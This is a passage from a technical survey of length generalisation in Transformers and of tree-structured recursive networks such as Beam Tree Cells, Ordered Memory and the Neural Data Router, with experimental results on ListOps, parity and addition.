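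*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the bound on how many examples a learner needs from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. It does so by showing that highly repetitive strings, which have short descriptions, are enough to distinguish any two programs.

This may explain why Transformers fail to generalise on parity even when a string can contain at most 50 *a*s. That task is in the class, because a program can list the even numbers from 0 to 50. But the program gets longer as the limit rises, and the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the program's length. Checking for more than 50 *a*s takes a much shorter program, and Transformers learn that task well. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that parity with a limit on *a*s needs so many examples.

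In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) asked whether it is better to add more training strings or longer ones. For fixed-precision Transformers without positional encodings, they derived a threshold length C, below which there is no guarantee. With a two-symbol alphabet and a C of 20, training on strings of up to 20 symbols could require about a million times as many examples as training on very long strings. Training on strings of up to 40 symbols would require at most twice as many.

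Experiments with ordinary training showed the same general pattern. For a fixed number of training tokens, using longer strings was often better than using more strings. The theory can't be used to predict how long the strings should be for a particular model because its constants are too large.

### Learning each length separately

If a model has learned one rule for all lengths, examples of one length should help it with the others. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, using sums modulo a fixed number (parity is the sum modulo 2). They compared a six-layer Transformer with recurrent networks, including a one-layer LSTM, and searched for the smallest training set from which each could learn the task. They tried three learning rates and five random seeds at each size, and counted the size as sufficient if any run succeeded.

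The table gives the number of training sequences needed to learn parity when the model receives only the final answer. Training and test sequences both range in length from 2 to the maximum shown.

| Maximum length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |

The search allowed up to 16 million sequences at a maximum length of 30. The Transformer's problem therefore also occurs on inputs no longer than those in training.

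Ebrahimi and colleagues then measured how much of what the models learn at one length carries over to others. They trained a separate model for each length from 2 to 10, added up the examples these models needed, and divided the total by the number of examples one model needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that examples of one length help with others, while below 1, training separate models takes less data.

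For sums modulo 5, the Transformer scored about 1 or less in every format. Its lowest score, 0.28, came when it wrote out all the running totals after reading the input, which was also the format in which it needed the least data. In that format, it needed only about 30 examples when every sequence had ten numbers, but 1,100 when lengths ranged from 2 to 10. The recurrent networks scored well above 1 when they gave only the final answer or gave the running total as they read each number. When they had to write the totals afterwards, they scored about 1, probably because they had to remember the whole input.

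The settings with high scores were also those in which models generalised to sequences twice as long. The Transformer stayed near chance at double length in all of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues infer that it learns largely separate solutions for different lengths. This conclusion is indirect, because the measure compares amounts of data and doesn't examine the solutions, but it fits the failure at double length. A recurrent network's single cell makes a reusable rule easier to learn.

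### Positions the model has never seen

Positional encodings can also make a rule stop working beyond the training length. If a model learns a separate vector for each position and trains on sequences of up to 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting value. Sine and cosine waves provide a vector for every position, but the network was not trained on the vectors for later positions.

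Relative encodings, such as ALiBi, use the distance between two tokens instead. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys so that their score depends on how far apart they are. Longer inputs still contain distances that did not occur in training. FIRE reduces this problem by dividing a function of the distance by the same function of the query token's position. The result stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is, and a small network turns it into an adjustment to the attention score. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) used FIRE for addition.

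A model that generates text from left to right can also work without positional encodings. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, and the model can learn to infer order from this. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without encodings did better on simple algorithmic tasks than models with specialised ones, but in their own experiments FIRE did better than no encoding.

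Another remedy is to randomise positions during training. A five-token input might get the positions 3, 17, 40, 41 and 96, so that the model trains on large position numbers without needing long inputs. Huang and colleagues used a simpler version that shifts the whole input by a random amount. Their models still failed on tasks outside C-RASP, even though every position vector needed in testing had been trained. Unseen positions therefore can't explain these failures, though they do explain some others on longer inputs.

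### Adding longer numbers

Addition tests both whether a model has learned the right rule and whether it can track positions, because it has to find the matching digits, add them and carry. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Nogueira and others, in which models with up to three billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits. Models trained on 30 digits, however, generalised to 60 digits.

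Zhou and colleagues trained a Transformer with 25 million parameters on 30 million additions of numbers with up to 40 digits. Their most successful method combined FIRE with randomised positions and two changes to the text. They reversed the digits, so that the model could start with the units and carry as it went. They also put a letter before each digit to mark its place, so that the model could find the digits that belong together by matching letters. Before reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes `a4b2+a3b9=a8b1`.

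In the best of ten runs, the model got more than 98% of 100-digit additions right. These numbers were 2.5 times the training length, and the previous record was 1.5 times. Without the letters, none of the positional encodings tested generalised to longer numbers, and some models did badly even on 40 digits.

The ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All had almost no training loss and were perfect on lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Changing the order of the training examples also made a large difference. This is direct evidence that models trained on the same data can learn different rules, and that their accuracy at familiar lengths doesn't show which rule they learned.

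When models trained on 10-digit addition were given 11-digit numbers, they often used a digit next to the one they should have added. Carrying wasn't the main obstacle, since errors were about equally common with and without a carry.

Huang and colleagues' theory helps explain why matching digits is so hard. They proved that the amount of information the second half of a limit Transformer's input can receive from the first half grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. When the input is two long numbers, the second half needs every digit of the first number. That takes more than 3,300 bits for 1,000-digit numbers, a requirement that doubles when the numbers are twice as long, so ordinary addition is outside the class.

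The place letters make the task easier, but they have to come from a fixed set. Zhou and colleagues' experiments used a set of 102 symbols, and longer numbers would need more. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP, which provides similar guarantees when the vocabulary can grow, again for an idealised learner.

### Whether pretraining removes the limits

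Language models learn from far more varied text than the small models in these experiments, so they might acquire more general rules. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on copying and retrieval, using open Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The results only partly matched the theory. The models copied sequences of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly even when tokens repeated, although general copying is outside the class. They did poorly on a task inside the class, finding the token that follows the first occurrence of a given token (for *d* in *k d m d p*, the answer is *m*). They were also better at retrieving the token to the right of a given one than the token to its left, which the theory doesn't predict. Pretraining had evidently strengthened some abilities more than others.

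The predicted weakness in copying appeared on longer texts. Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens and examined the copies that were nearly right. Errors almost always began after a token that was followed by a different token elsewhere in the paragraph, as *d* is in the example above. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, so meaning may help them track their position in a text.

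The researchers then trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task separately, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. During training, they shifted positions at random so that the model would have seen the later ones before testing. The model was perfect on every task with a C-RASP program, including finding the token after the first *d*. It lost accuracy on every task without one, including copying with repeated tokens and finding the token after the last *d*. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

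Pretraining therefore didn't remove the limit in this experiment, but the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers counted only training runs that fitted the training data. Altabaa and colleagues also found that pretrained language models behave differently from small Transformers trained from scratch, which suggests that a theory of the architecture alone can't predict how pretrained models will behave. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether length generalisation matters in practice for models already trained on very long inputs.

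## Networks that learn which parts to combine first

In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM needed far less data than a Transformer to learn parity, probably because the LSTM applies the same cell at every step. A recursive network also reuses one cell, and it can apply it in the order the expression requires. To do this it needs the right tree, and on most tasks it has to find the tree itself.

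### What the right tree does for the cell

Nangia and Bowman illustrate ListOps with the expression `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`, whose value is 9. In the correct tree, the cell works through each list from the left, so it makes these eight combinations:

| Left part | Right part | What the new vector has to represent |
|---|---|---|
| `[MAX` | 2 | a MAX list, highest number so far 2 |
| MAX list | 9 | a MAX list, highest number so far 9 |
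| `[MIN` | 4 | a MIN list, lowest number so far 4 |
| MIN list | 7 | a MIN list, lowest number so far 4 |
| MIN list | `]` | the number 4 |
| MAX list | the number 4 | a MAX list, highest number so far 9 |
| MAX list | 0 | a MAX list, highest number so far 9 |
| MAX list | `]` | the number 9 |

After the fifth combination, a single vector for the number 4 has replaced the inner list. The cell can then process this vector like any other digit in the outer list. The same replacement happens at every level of nesting, so a cell that has learned to handle two levels has already processed the kinds of input it will receive at 20.

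The order within each list matters too. If the cell started from the right, it would combine the numbers before reaching the operator and would have to store all of them, because the operator determines whether to keep the highest, the lowest or the total. With the correct trees, a tree-structured LSTM got 94.7% of ListOps expressions right using vectors of only 48 numbers.

### The gated recursive cell

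Many of the combinations in the table leave one part unchanged. Adding 0 to the MAX list, for example, should return the MAX list. The plain cell y = tanh(M[l; r] + b) has to learn to reproduce the unchanged part's vector through a matrix and a tanh, and small errors can build up over many steps.

Shen and colleagues designed the gated recursive cell, which can copy a child directly. In the version that Ray Chowdhury and Caragea use, the cell joins the two child vectors l and r and passes them through a small feed-forward network like the one in a Transformer layer:

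[u; v; w; c] = M₂ GELU(M₁[l; r] + b₁) + b₂

y = LN(σ(u) ⊙ l + σ(v) ⊙ r + σ(w) ⊙ c)

If each child has *n* entries, the hidden layer and the output each have 4*n*, and the cell splits the output into four vectors of *n* entries. M₁, M₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The function σ turns each entry of u, v and w into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. These numbers, called gates, set how much of the left child, the right child and the newly computed vector c goes into the parent y. Layer normalisation (LN) then rescales the result so that vectors stay in a similar range at every level.

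The cell can ignore the 0 in the MAX list by setting the gates for l close to 1 and the others close to 0. It can work out a new total for SUM by relying on c instead.

Shen and colleagues tested how much the cell matters by putting a simpler one into their network, Ordered Memory, which has to learn the tree itself. Accuracy fell from 99.97% to 63.1% on ListOps and from 92% to 53% on logical formulas with 12 operators, close to what always giving the most common answer would score on those formulas. When given the correct trees, the simpler cell scored 96% on the same formulas, the highest accuracy of all. So it could compute the answers but made the tree much harder to learn.

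### When nobody supplies the tree

For natural language, a network can take its trees from a parser. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) still does this to build sentence representations. But training a parser usually requires sentences that linguists have annotated by hand, which is expensive. A parser trained on one kind of text may also do badly on another, and the annotations may not suit the task.

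The alternative is a latent tree, which the network learns from the final answers alone. This is hard because there are so many possible trees. Nine tokens allow 1,430 binary trees, and 20 tokens allow about 1.8 billion.

Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, avoid listing whole trees by building one tree a step at a time. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea call this easy-first merging, after an earlier parsing method:

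1. The cell computes a possible parent for every pair of neighbours.
2. A learned vector q gives each parent a score, the dot product of q with the parent's vector.
3. The parent with the highest score replaces its two children, and everything else stays as it was.
4. The network repeats these steps until one vector remains.

An expression with nine tokens therefore takes eight merges. The network chooses among eight pairs for the first merge, seven for the second, and so on.

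Choosing which pair to merge is hard to learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would change the loss. A small change to the scores usually leaves the same pair with the highest score, so the choice and its effect on the loss stay the same. Occasionally a different pair gets the highest score, and the loss jumps. Neither case gives the network a usable signal about which pair it should have merged.

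### The Gumbel-Tree model

Choi and colleagues dealt with this by using one calculation to produce the answer and another to compute the gradient. A softmax first turns the scores into a probability *pᵢ* for each pair. During training, the model adds random noise *gᵢ* to each log probability and merges the pair with the highest total. This noise, called Gumbel noise, is *gᵢ* = −log(−log *uᵢ*), where *uᵢ* is a random number between 0 and 1. Adding it makes the model choose each pair with probability *pᵢ*.

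For the gradient, the model replaces this hard choice with soft weights:

yᵢ = exp((log *pᵢ* + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log *pⱼ* + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the largest weight is to 1. Suppose three pairs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model merges only the first pair and uses that parent in the rest of the calculation. When it computes gradients, it acts as if it had used a mixture of all three parents in these proportions. This straight-through method gives every pair some gradient.

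Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient is biased, because it comes from a calculation the model didn't carry out, but argued that the method works well in practice. Their largest model got 86.0% on a standard test of whether one English sentence follows from another, about the same as the best sentence encoders of the time. Their models also did better than earlier tree networks trained on parse trees, and they suggested that the best tree for a task may differ from the syntactic one.

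ListOps showed that the model wasn't learning useful trees. Over Nangia and Bowman's four runs, the model averaged 57.6% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary LSTM of the same size. Trees from different runs had an average F1 of 32.3, a measure of how many groupings two trees have in common, which was hardly more than the 30.1 for random trees. Nangia and Bowman suspect that the model kept changing its trees, so the cell never had a stable set of inputs to learn from.

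Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, tested whether the biased gradient was the cause. They separated the parser's weights from those of the cell that computes the sentence vector, and trained the parser by reinforcement learning. The parser samples a tree, the cell follows that tree to compute an answer, and trees that lead to a lower loss become more likely. The resulting gradient is unbiased but very noisy.

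They tried two ways to make training more stable. One subtracts a baseline from the reward, so the parser learns from how much better a tree did than expected. The other, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the parser, which allows several updates in a row. The table shows average accuracy on ListOps.

| Baseline | Without PPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 66.5% |
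| Average of recent rewards | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| Reward of the parser's preferred tree for the same expression | 64.0% | 99.2% |

Only one combination of methods worked reliably, and it included both comparing trees for the same expression and training with PPO. Long expressions are harder whatever the tree, so without the comparison the parser would learn to avoid good merges that happened to occur in them. Without PPO, the cell learns faster than the parser and adapts to the poor trees produced early in training, after which better trees no longer appear better.

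The plain version has an unbiased gradient but got only 66.2%, so removing the bias wasn't enough. Noise and the difference in learning speed were also obstacles. The Gumbel-Tree model may well be hindered by the difference in learning speed too, because it also trains a cell and a set of scores together.

### Beam Tree Cells

Easy-first merging also can't undo a wrong merge. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea addressed this in 2023 with Beam Tree Cells, which keep several partial trees, or beams, at once. Each beam's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its merges so far, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

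Take the list `[MAX 2 9 ]`, a beam size of 2 and some made-up probabilities. The network starts with one beam and considers three merges:

| First merge | Probability | Log score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with 9 | 0.5 | −0.69 | yes |
| `[MAX` with 2 | 0.4 | −0.92 | yes |
| 9 with `]` | 0.1 | −2.30 | no |

A greedy method would merge 2 and 9 and be stuck with a pair of numbers that it has to store until the operator joins them. The beam search also keeps the better merge, which came second. Each beam now has three units and two possible merges:

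| Beam | Second merge | Probability | Total log score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[MAX` (2 9) `]` | `[MAX` with (2 9) | 0.6 | −1.20 | yes |
| `[MAX` (2 9) `]` | (2 9) with `]` | 0.4 | −1.61 | no |
| (`[MAX` 2) 9 `]` | (`[MAX` 2) with 9 | 0.9 | −1.02 | yes |
| (`[MAX` 2) 9 `]` | 9 with `]` | 0.1 | −3.22 | no |

The tree that starts with MAX and 2 now ranks first. Both remaining beams have two units left, so the last merge involves no choice. The network then applies a softmax to the two scores, which gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and uses these to average the two root vectors.

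This average makes the scores trainable without a straight-through gradient. If the correct tree leads to a better answer, gradient descent can reduce the loss by raising the scores of that tree's merges, which increases its weight in the average. However, the gradient reaches only the beams that survive, so if the right tree drops out early, the network learns nothing about it from that example.

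Keeping several trees doesn't help unless they compete. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also ran five Gumbel-Tree models side by side with shared weights and averaged their outputs. This got 89.3% of ListOps expressions right when they were like those in training, but only 25.1% when they had 900 to 1,000 tokens. An older parsing method with beam search, which reads from left to right and decides at each step whether to merge, got 26.3% of the long expressions right. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suspect that this method did badly partly because it never compares all the possible merges, and partly because gradients have to pass through about twice as many steps as there are tokens.

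### Letting discarded trees learn too

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea designed an operator called OneSoft to pass gradients to beams that would otherwise be discarded. With a beam size of *k*, it keeps the best *k* − 1 beams and fills the last place with a weighted average of the rest.

In the example, the beam with (`[MAX` 2) and 9 merged stays as it is. The other three have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.04, so OneSoft gives them weights of 0.56, 0.37 and 0.07. It uses these weights to average their first vectors, their second vectors and their log scores, giving a combined log score of −1.50. The resulting beam doesn't correspond to any one tree, but all three trees now receive some gradient. After training, the network goes back to keeping the best *k* beams.

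OneSoft averages only one beam as a compromise. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea made the whole selection soft, accuracy on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens fell to 29.4%, probably because repeated averaging blurs the vectors. OneSoft helps most with few beams. With a beam size of 2, it raised accuracy on these expressions from 50.2% to 91%.

### Scoring every tree at once

Another approach is to consider all the trees, which is possible because different trees share many of their parts. The CYK algorithm fills in a chart with one entry for every stretch of neighbouring tokens, starting with the shortest. Maillard, Clark and Yogatama turned it into a recursive network in 2017. For the stretch `[MAX 2 9`, the network can combine `[MAX` with (2 9) or (`[MAX` 2) with 9. It computes both parents, averages them, weighted by their scores, and stores the result for use in longer stretches.

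This method needs ten combinations for four tokens and 166,650 for 100 tokens. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea tested a network of this kind, which got 93.75% of ListOps expressions with 200 to 300 tokens right but was too slow to run on longer ones. Averaging can also mix incompatible analyses in each stored vector.

In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) used a chart to learn trees by training a network only to reproduce its input. The network merges a sentence into one vector and is trained to recover the words from it. They expected this training to favor grammatical trees because these should make a sentence easier to compress.

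For every way of splitting a stretch of the input in two, one small network merges the parts and another reconstructs them from the result. The smaller the reconstruction error, the higher the split's score. The chart adds up the scores of all the trees, but passes only one vector upwards from each stretch. The network picks that vector with a hard choice and a straight-through gradient, as in the Gumbel-Tree model. With the hard choice, the median model produced a valid tree for 55% of new sentences, compared with 44% with a soft average.

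The results depended heavily on the random starting weights. With the same data and settings, some models produced valid trees for 1% of new sentences and others for all of them. Kemal and Lieck therefore trained 24 models at a time and kept the eight that agreed most with the others. They built trees from the eight models' majority votes on which words belong together, then trained a final model on those trees. Over seven repetitions, the final models averaged 93% valid trees, compared with 42% for a simple rule that always branches to the right.

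The sentences had at most eight words from a vocabulary of 19, so this is a much smaller problem than parsing English. Kemal and Lieck also saw results scored against the correct trees before choosing how many models to keep. Still, the experiment shows that instability in learning trees, which Nangia and Bowman found in 2018, remains a problem even on very short inputs.

### Ordered Memory

Ordered Memory (Shen et al., 2019) reads the input from left to right like a recurrent network but stores unfinished parts separately. It imitates a shift-reduce parser, which keeps parts on a stack and either puts the next token on top (shift) or combines the top two items into one (reduce).

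Suppose the network has read `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4` in the earlier example. Ideally, its memory then holds two partial lists, a MAX list with 9 as its highest number and a MIN list with 4 as its lowest. The next number, 7, joins the MIN list, and the closing bracket completes that list. When the 0 arrives, the network combines the MIN result with the MAX list before adding the 0.

It does this in three steps for each new token:

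1. From the previous token, the network has already prepared several candidates: that token alone, the token combined with the top item of the stack, that result combined with the next item, and so on. Attention compares the new token with these candidates to decide which of them to keep.
2. The network writes the chosen candidate to memory and removes the parts it contains.
3. The gated recursive cell prepares a new series of candidates that include the new token.

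The network thus places each token only after seeing the next one. That token can provide the information needed to decide, for example, whether a list has ended.

The choice is soft, so gradients can pass through it. Earlier networks with soft stacks had trouble because partly removing an item mixes every item with the one below it. Ordered Memory adds up the attention weights along the stack, and the totals determine how much of each item is replaced. Items deeper than the affected ones have a total of zero, so they stay unchanged.

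On the original ListOps test, the network's trees fully matched the correct ones. Its trees for logical formulas varied between runs, with an average F1 of 84.3, but accuracy hardly changed. Shen and colleagues found that many of the differences were harmless, since a series of operations can often be grouped in more than one way without changing the result.

### Results on longer expressions

In 2023, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea compared these networks by training them on about 75,000 ListOps expressions of at most 100 tokens, with at most five arguments per operator. All the networks used the gated recursive cell. The original ListOps data are deeply nested, so the longer test expressions don't go beyond the training depth. The table gives the median accuracy of three runs, except for the CYK network, which they ran once.

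| Network | Original test set | 200–300 tokens | 900–1,000 tokens | 10 arguments | 15 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 84.05% | 33.85% | 15.1% | 37.35% | 30.1% |
| Balanced tree | 59.4% | 44.85% | 35.7% | 45.88% | 45.25% |
| Random tree | 70.56% | 48.7% | 37.53% | 54.8% | 55.6% |
| Gumbel-Tree | 74.89% | 47.6% | 37.9% | 51.35% | 50.5% |
| CYK | 97.87% | 93.75% | – | 60.75% | 42.45% |
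| Ordered Memory | 99.88% | 99.55% | 76.9% | 84.15% | 75.05% |
| Beam Tree | 99.39% | 96.15% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 63.7% |
| Beam Tree with OneSoft | 99.92% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 76.05% | 67.9% |
| Correct tree supplied | 99.95% | 99.88% | 100% | 80.5% | 79% |

On the longest expressions, the Gumbel-Tree model was no better than a network that uses random trees, so anything it had learned about structure did not help there. Beam search more than doubled its accuracy, and OneSoft closed most of the remaining gap to a network given the correct trees. Since all the networks use the same cell, the differences come from how they choose the tree and pass information along it. CRvNN, a continuous version of the recursive network, did equally well on long expressions, with 98% accuracy.

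The medians don't show how much accuracy varied. Beam Tree with OneSoft averaged 92.2% on the longest expressions, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Ordered Memory was less stable than the plain Beam Tree network in another experiment, where Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained both on 100,000 expressions with at most six levels of nesting and ran each ten times. On expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, the plain Beam Tree network averaged 97.85% and Ordered Memory 61.85%, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 29.1 points. Both were almost perfect on expressions of up to 100 tokens with eight to ten levels, so nesting deeper than in training was no longer a problem by itself.

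OneSoft isn't always an improvement. On logical formulas with 12 operators, both Beam Tree versions scored about 93%, as did a network given the correct trees. But when the training data contained no formulas with *and* followed by a negation, the plain version got 94.2% of such formulas right, while the OneSoft version got 78.0%.

The choice of tree also matters much less for ordinary English. On a large set of sentence pairs, where the network has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the Beam Tree network got 71.6%, the recurrent network 71.2% and random trees 72.2%. This makes it doubtful that Choi and colleagues' good results on a similar task came from finding better trees. When the experimenters made sentences longer by adding statements that are always true, the Beam Tree network got 64.7%, compared with 61.4% for random trees and 49% for the recurrent network.

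In a few English sentences that Ray Chowdhury and Caragea examined, the network's trees looked only partly sensible. "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" can mean that the speaker or the elephant was in the pajamas, and the network kept trees for both readings. But the tree with the highest weight grouped "shot an" and "elephant in", groupings that match neither reading.

Some tasks don't require a network to find the tree. In 2 + 3 + 4, the result is the same whichever addition comes first, a property called associativity. Pert and colleagues designed a cell that tends to be associative and always applied it along a balanced tree. After training on strings of up to 40 tokens, it was perfect on 18 of 21 regular languages at lengths of 41 to 500. In ListOps, however, brackets determine the grouping. The new cell averaged 74.7% within the training limits for nesting and arguments, and 45.9% when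 expressions had up to five levels instead of three. The gated recursive cell did better along the same balanced trees, but its average also fell, from 84.1% to 49.6%.

### More arguments: a failure of the cell

Even with the correct trees, the network got only 79% of expressions with 15 arguments per operator right. These expressions have 100 to 1,000 tokens, but the same network was perfect on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens with at most five arguments. Since neither the trees nor the length can explain the errors, they must come from the cell, which has learned to process lists of up to five numbers but not a fully general rule for lists.

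The four operations probably contribute differently to the failure. For MAX, MIN and SUM, the cell needs to store only the operator and one digit, however long the list is. The median needs more memory, although Nangia and Bowman say that this small, constant amount is enough for every operation in ListOps. The median of the first ten numbers isn't enough to work out the median of all 15, so the cell has to keep track of the whole list until the end. In training, it never had to store more than five numbers. Measuring accuracy separately for each operation would show how much of the failure this extra memory demand explains.

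A poor tree lowers the score further. With 15 arguments, Beam Tree with OneSoft scored 11 points below the network with the correct trees, although the two had been within three points of each other on the longest expressions. *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) later closed this gap with a more efficient version of the network, which averaged 79.6% on 15 arguments, compared with 79.5% for the network with the correct trees. Learning better trees can therefore bring a network to about 80%, but going further seems to require a different cell or a different way of using it.

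Ordered Memory's results suggest that how a network uses its cell matters. With ten arguments, it scored 84.15%, higher than the network given the correct trees, even though both use the same kind of cell. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea think its memory may make it better suited to longer lists, but they didn't identify the mechanism. With 15 arguments, it no longer had an advantage over the network given the correct trees.

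### Merging only neighbours

Beam Tree Cells, like the Gumbel-Tree model, merge only units that are next to each other. This keeps the search manageable, since 100 units form 99 neighbouring pairs but 4,950 pairs in all. The restriction does no harm in ListOps or the logical formulas, where brackets keep units that belong together next to each other.

In English, words that belong together can be far apart. In "What did Emma say that the cat found?", "what" is the thing found, but it is at the other end of the sentence from "found". The network can't combine the two words until it has merged everything between them into one of the two sides. By then, "found" is part of a larger unit, whose vector also has to represent Emma, the cat and the fact that something is missing. AM-Parser failed on the same kind of question because its trees couldn't have crossing links.

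In a tree, each part also has only one parent, so the network can't use a result in two places. In "Emma wanted to sleep", Emma is both the one who wants and the one who sleeps. A graph could link her to both verbs, while a tree has to carry the information upwards through shared vectors.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea argue that these limits matter less than they seem to, because the cell can store information it can't use yet and apply it after a later merge, as a recurrent network does with nested expressions. But recurrent networks are the least accurate on long ListOps expressions, which suggests this workaround becomes unreliable when the cell has to store a lot at once. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest networks that can build more general graphs for future work.

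## Two designs between Transformer and tree: the Neural Data Router and the continuous recursive network

Csordás and colleagues built the Neural Data Router, which they tested on ListOps and function chains, by restricting how information moves between tokens in a Transformer. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea started from a recursive network, which either merges two neighbours or doesn't. They made that choice gradual so that gradient descent could train it, and called the result the Continuous Recursive Neural Network (CRvNN). In 2024, they showed that the two designs have much the same structure.

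Both keep one vector for every position in the input and repeat a single step with the same weights each time. *Retrieve* collects information for each position from other positions, and *compose* combines it with the vector already there:

H ← Compose(Retrieve(H), H)

H stands for all the vectors together. A standard Transformer layer also fits this description: attention retrieves, and the feed-forward network composes. The Router and CRvNN retrieve more selectively, and both can leave a vector unchanged.

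### Attention to the nearest match

Suppose the input begins `[MAX 2 [MIN 7`, and the model has to connect 7 to its operator. MAX and MIN are both operators, and softmax attention gives equal weights to tokens with equal scores. The Router's geometric attention favours the nearer one:

Pᵢⱼ = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ ∏ (1 − Pᵢₖ), for every position k closer to i than j is

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the token at j matches the query from i, and Aᵢⱼ is the resulting attention weight. The name comes from the geometric distribution, which gives the probability that the first success in a series of trials happens on a given trial. Here a match counts as a success, and every token has its own probability of matching. If two tokens are equally far away, the one on the right counts as closer. A token never attends to itself.

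With made-up match probabilities, the weights for the query from 7 are:

| Token | Distance from 7 | Match probability | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[MIN` | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) | 0.010 |
| `[MAX` | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.1) | 0.081 |

MIN gets about 11 times the weight of MAX, although both match equally well. A softmax over the same three scores would give each operator a weight of 0.497. Geometric weights don't have to add up to 1, so if nothing matches, the head's output is close to zero.

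The formula uses the order of tokens by distance instead of their position numbers, so longer inputs don't require position vectors the model has never trained on. Csordás and colleagues also added a learned term to each score that lets a token restrict its attention to the tokens on its left or the tokens on its right, which they found crucial in practice.

Nearest-match attention also suits a task that C-RASP can't express: deciding whether the last letter other than *e* is a *b*. A head that attends to the nearest letter other than *e* finds the answer directly. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) proves a related result for idealised Transformers in which each head picks a single earlier token. Networks that always break ties in favour of the match furthest back are strictly less powerful than networks that can also favour the nearest match, and exactly as powerful as softmax Transformers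 with fixed numerical precision.

### A gate that copies a vector forward

After attention, the Router computes a possible new vector u and a gate g for each position:

a = LN(attention output + h)

u = LN(FFN₁(a))

g = σ(FFN₂(a))

h ← g ⊙ u + (1 − g) ⊙ h

FFN₁ and FFN₂ are small feed-forward networks, LN is layer normalisation, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Where g is 0, the old vector passes to the next step unchanged. The gate depends on the output of attention, so an operator's gate can stay closed until its arguments are ready. Csordás and colleagues start the gate's bias at −3, which keeps the gates nearly closed early in training.

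They tested the two changes separately on their chains of nine or ten functions, where guessing would score 12.5%.

| Version | Order of application | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Relative positions, no gate | 23% | 13% |
| Relative positions and gate | 99% | 19% |
| Geometric attention, no gate | 16% | 15% |
| Geometric attention and gate | 100% | 100% |

The model gives its answer at the last position. In reverse order, the final function to apply is near the start of the input, so its distance from the last position changes with length. The version with relative positions and a gate had learned a fixed distance. Geometric attention removes this problem, but only the versions with a gate generalised well. Csordás and colleagues also tried replacing the gate with a mechanism that determines when to stop at each position. With geometric attention and longer training, this version reached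 97% with inputs in the order of application but only 45% in reverse.

The Router was also almost perfect on expressions with seven or eight levels, scoring 98% on arithmetic and 99% on ListOps. Its attention patterns on one ListOps expression suggest that it followed the nesting. The outermost operation is a SUM of 5, 0, 7 and two medians. One median is `MED(8, 5, 8)`, and the other contains two more operations:

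`MED(MIN(1, 7, 4, MAX(2, 4, 0, 8, 9)), 7)`

At first, MAX and `MED(8, 5, 8)` have all their arguments, so the Router starts on both in parallel. MIN has 1, 7 and 4 but still needs MAX's result. The Router writes 9 at MAX's position, then 8 at the position of `MED(8, 5, 8)`. Next, it connects the 9 to MIN, and three steps later it writes MIN's result, 1. Finally, two heads gather 1 and 7 for the remaining median. Csordás and colleagues also found parts of this pattern in an ordinary Transformer with relative positions, which may explain why that model got many of the deeper expressions right.

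### Deleting positions by degrees

A recursive network normally removes two children from the sequence after merging them. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2021), in *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks*, instead kept every position and gave each one an existence probability eᵢ, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 once the network has merged that position's vector into another.

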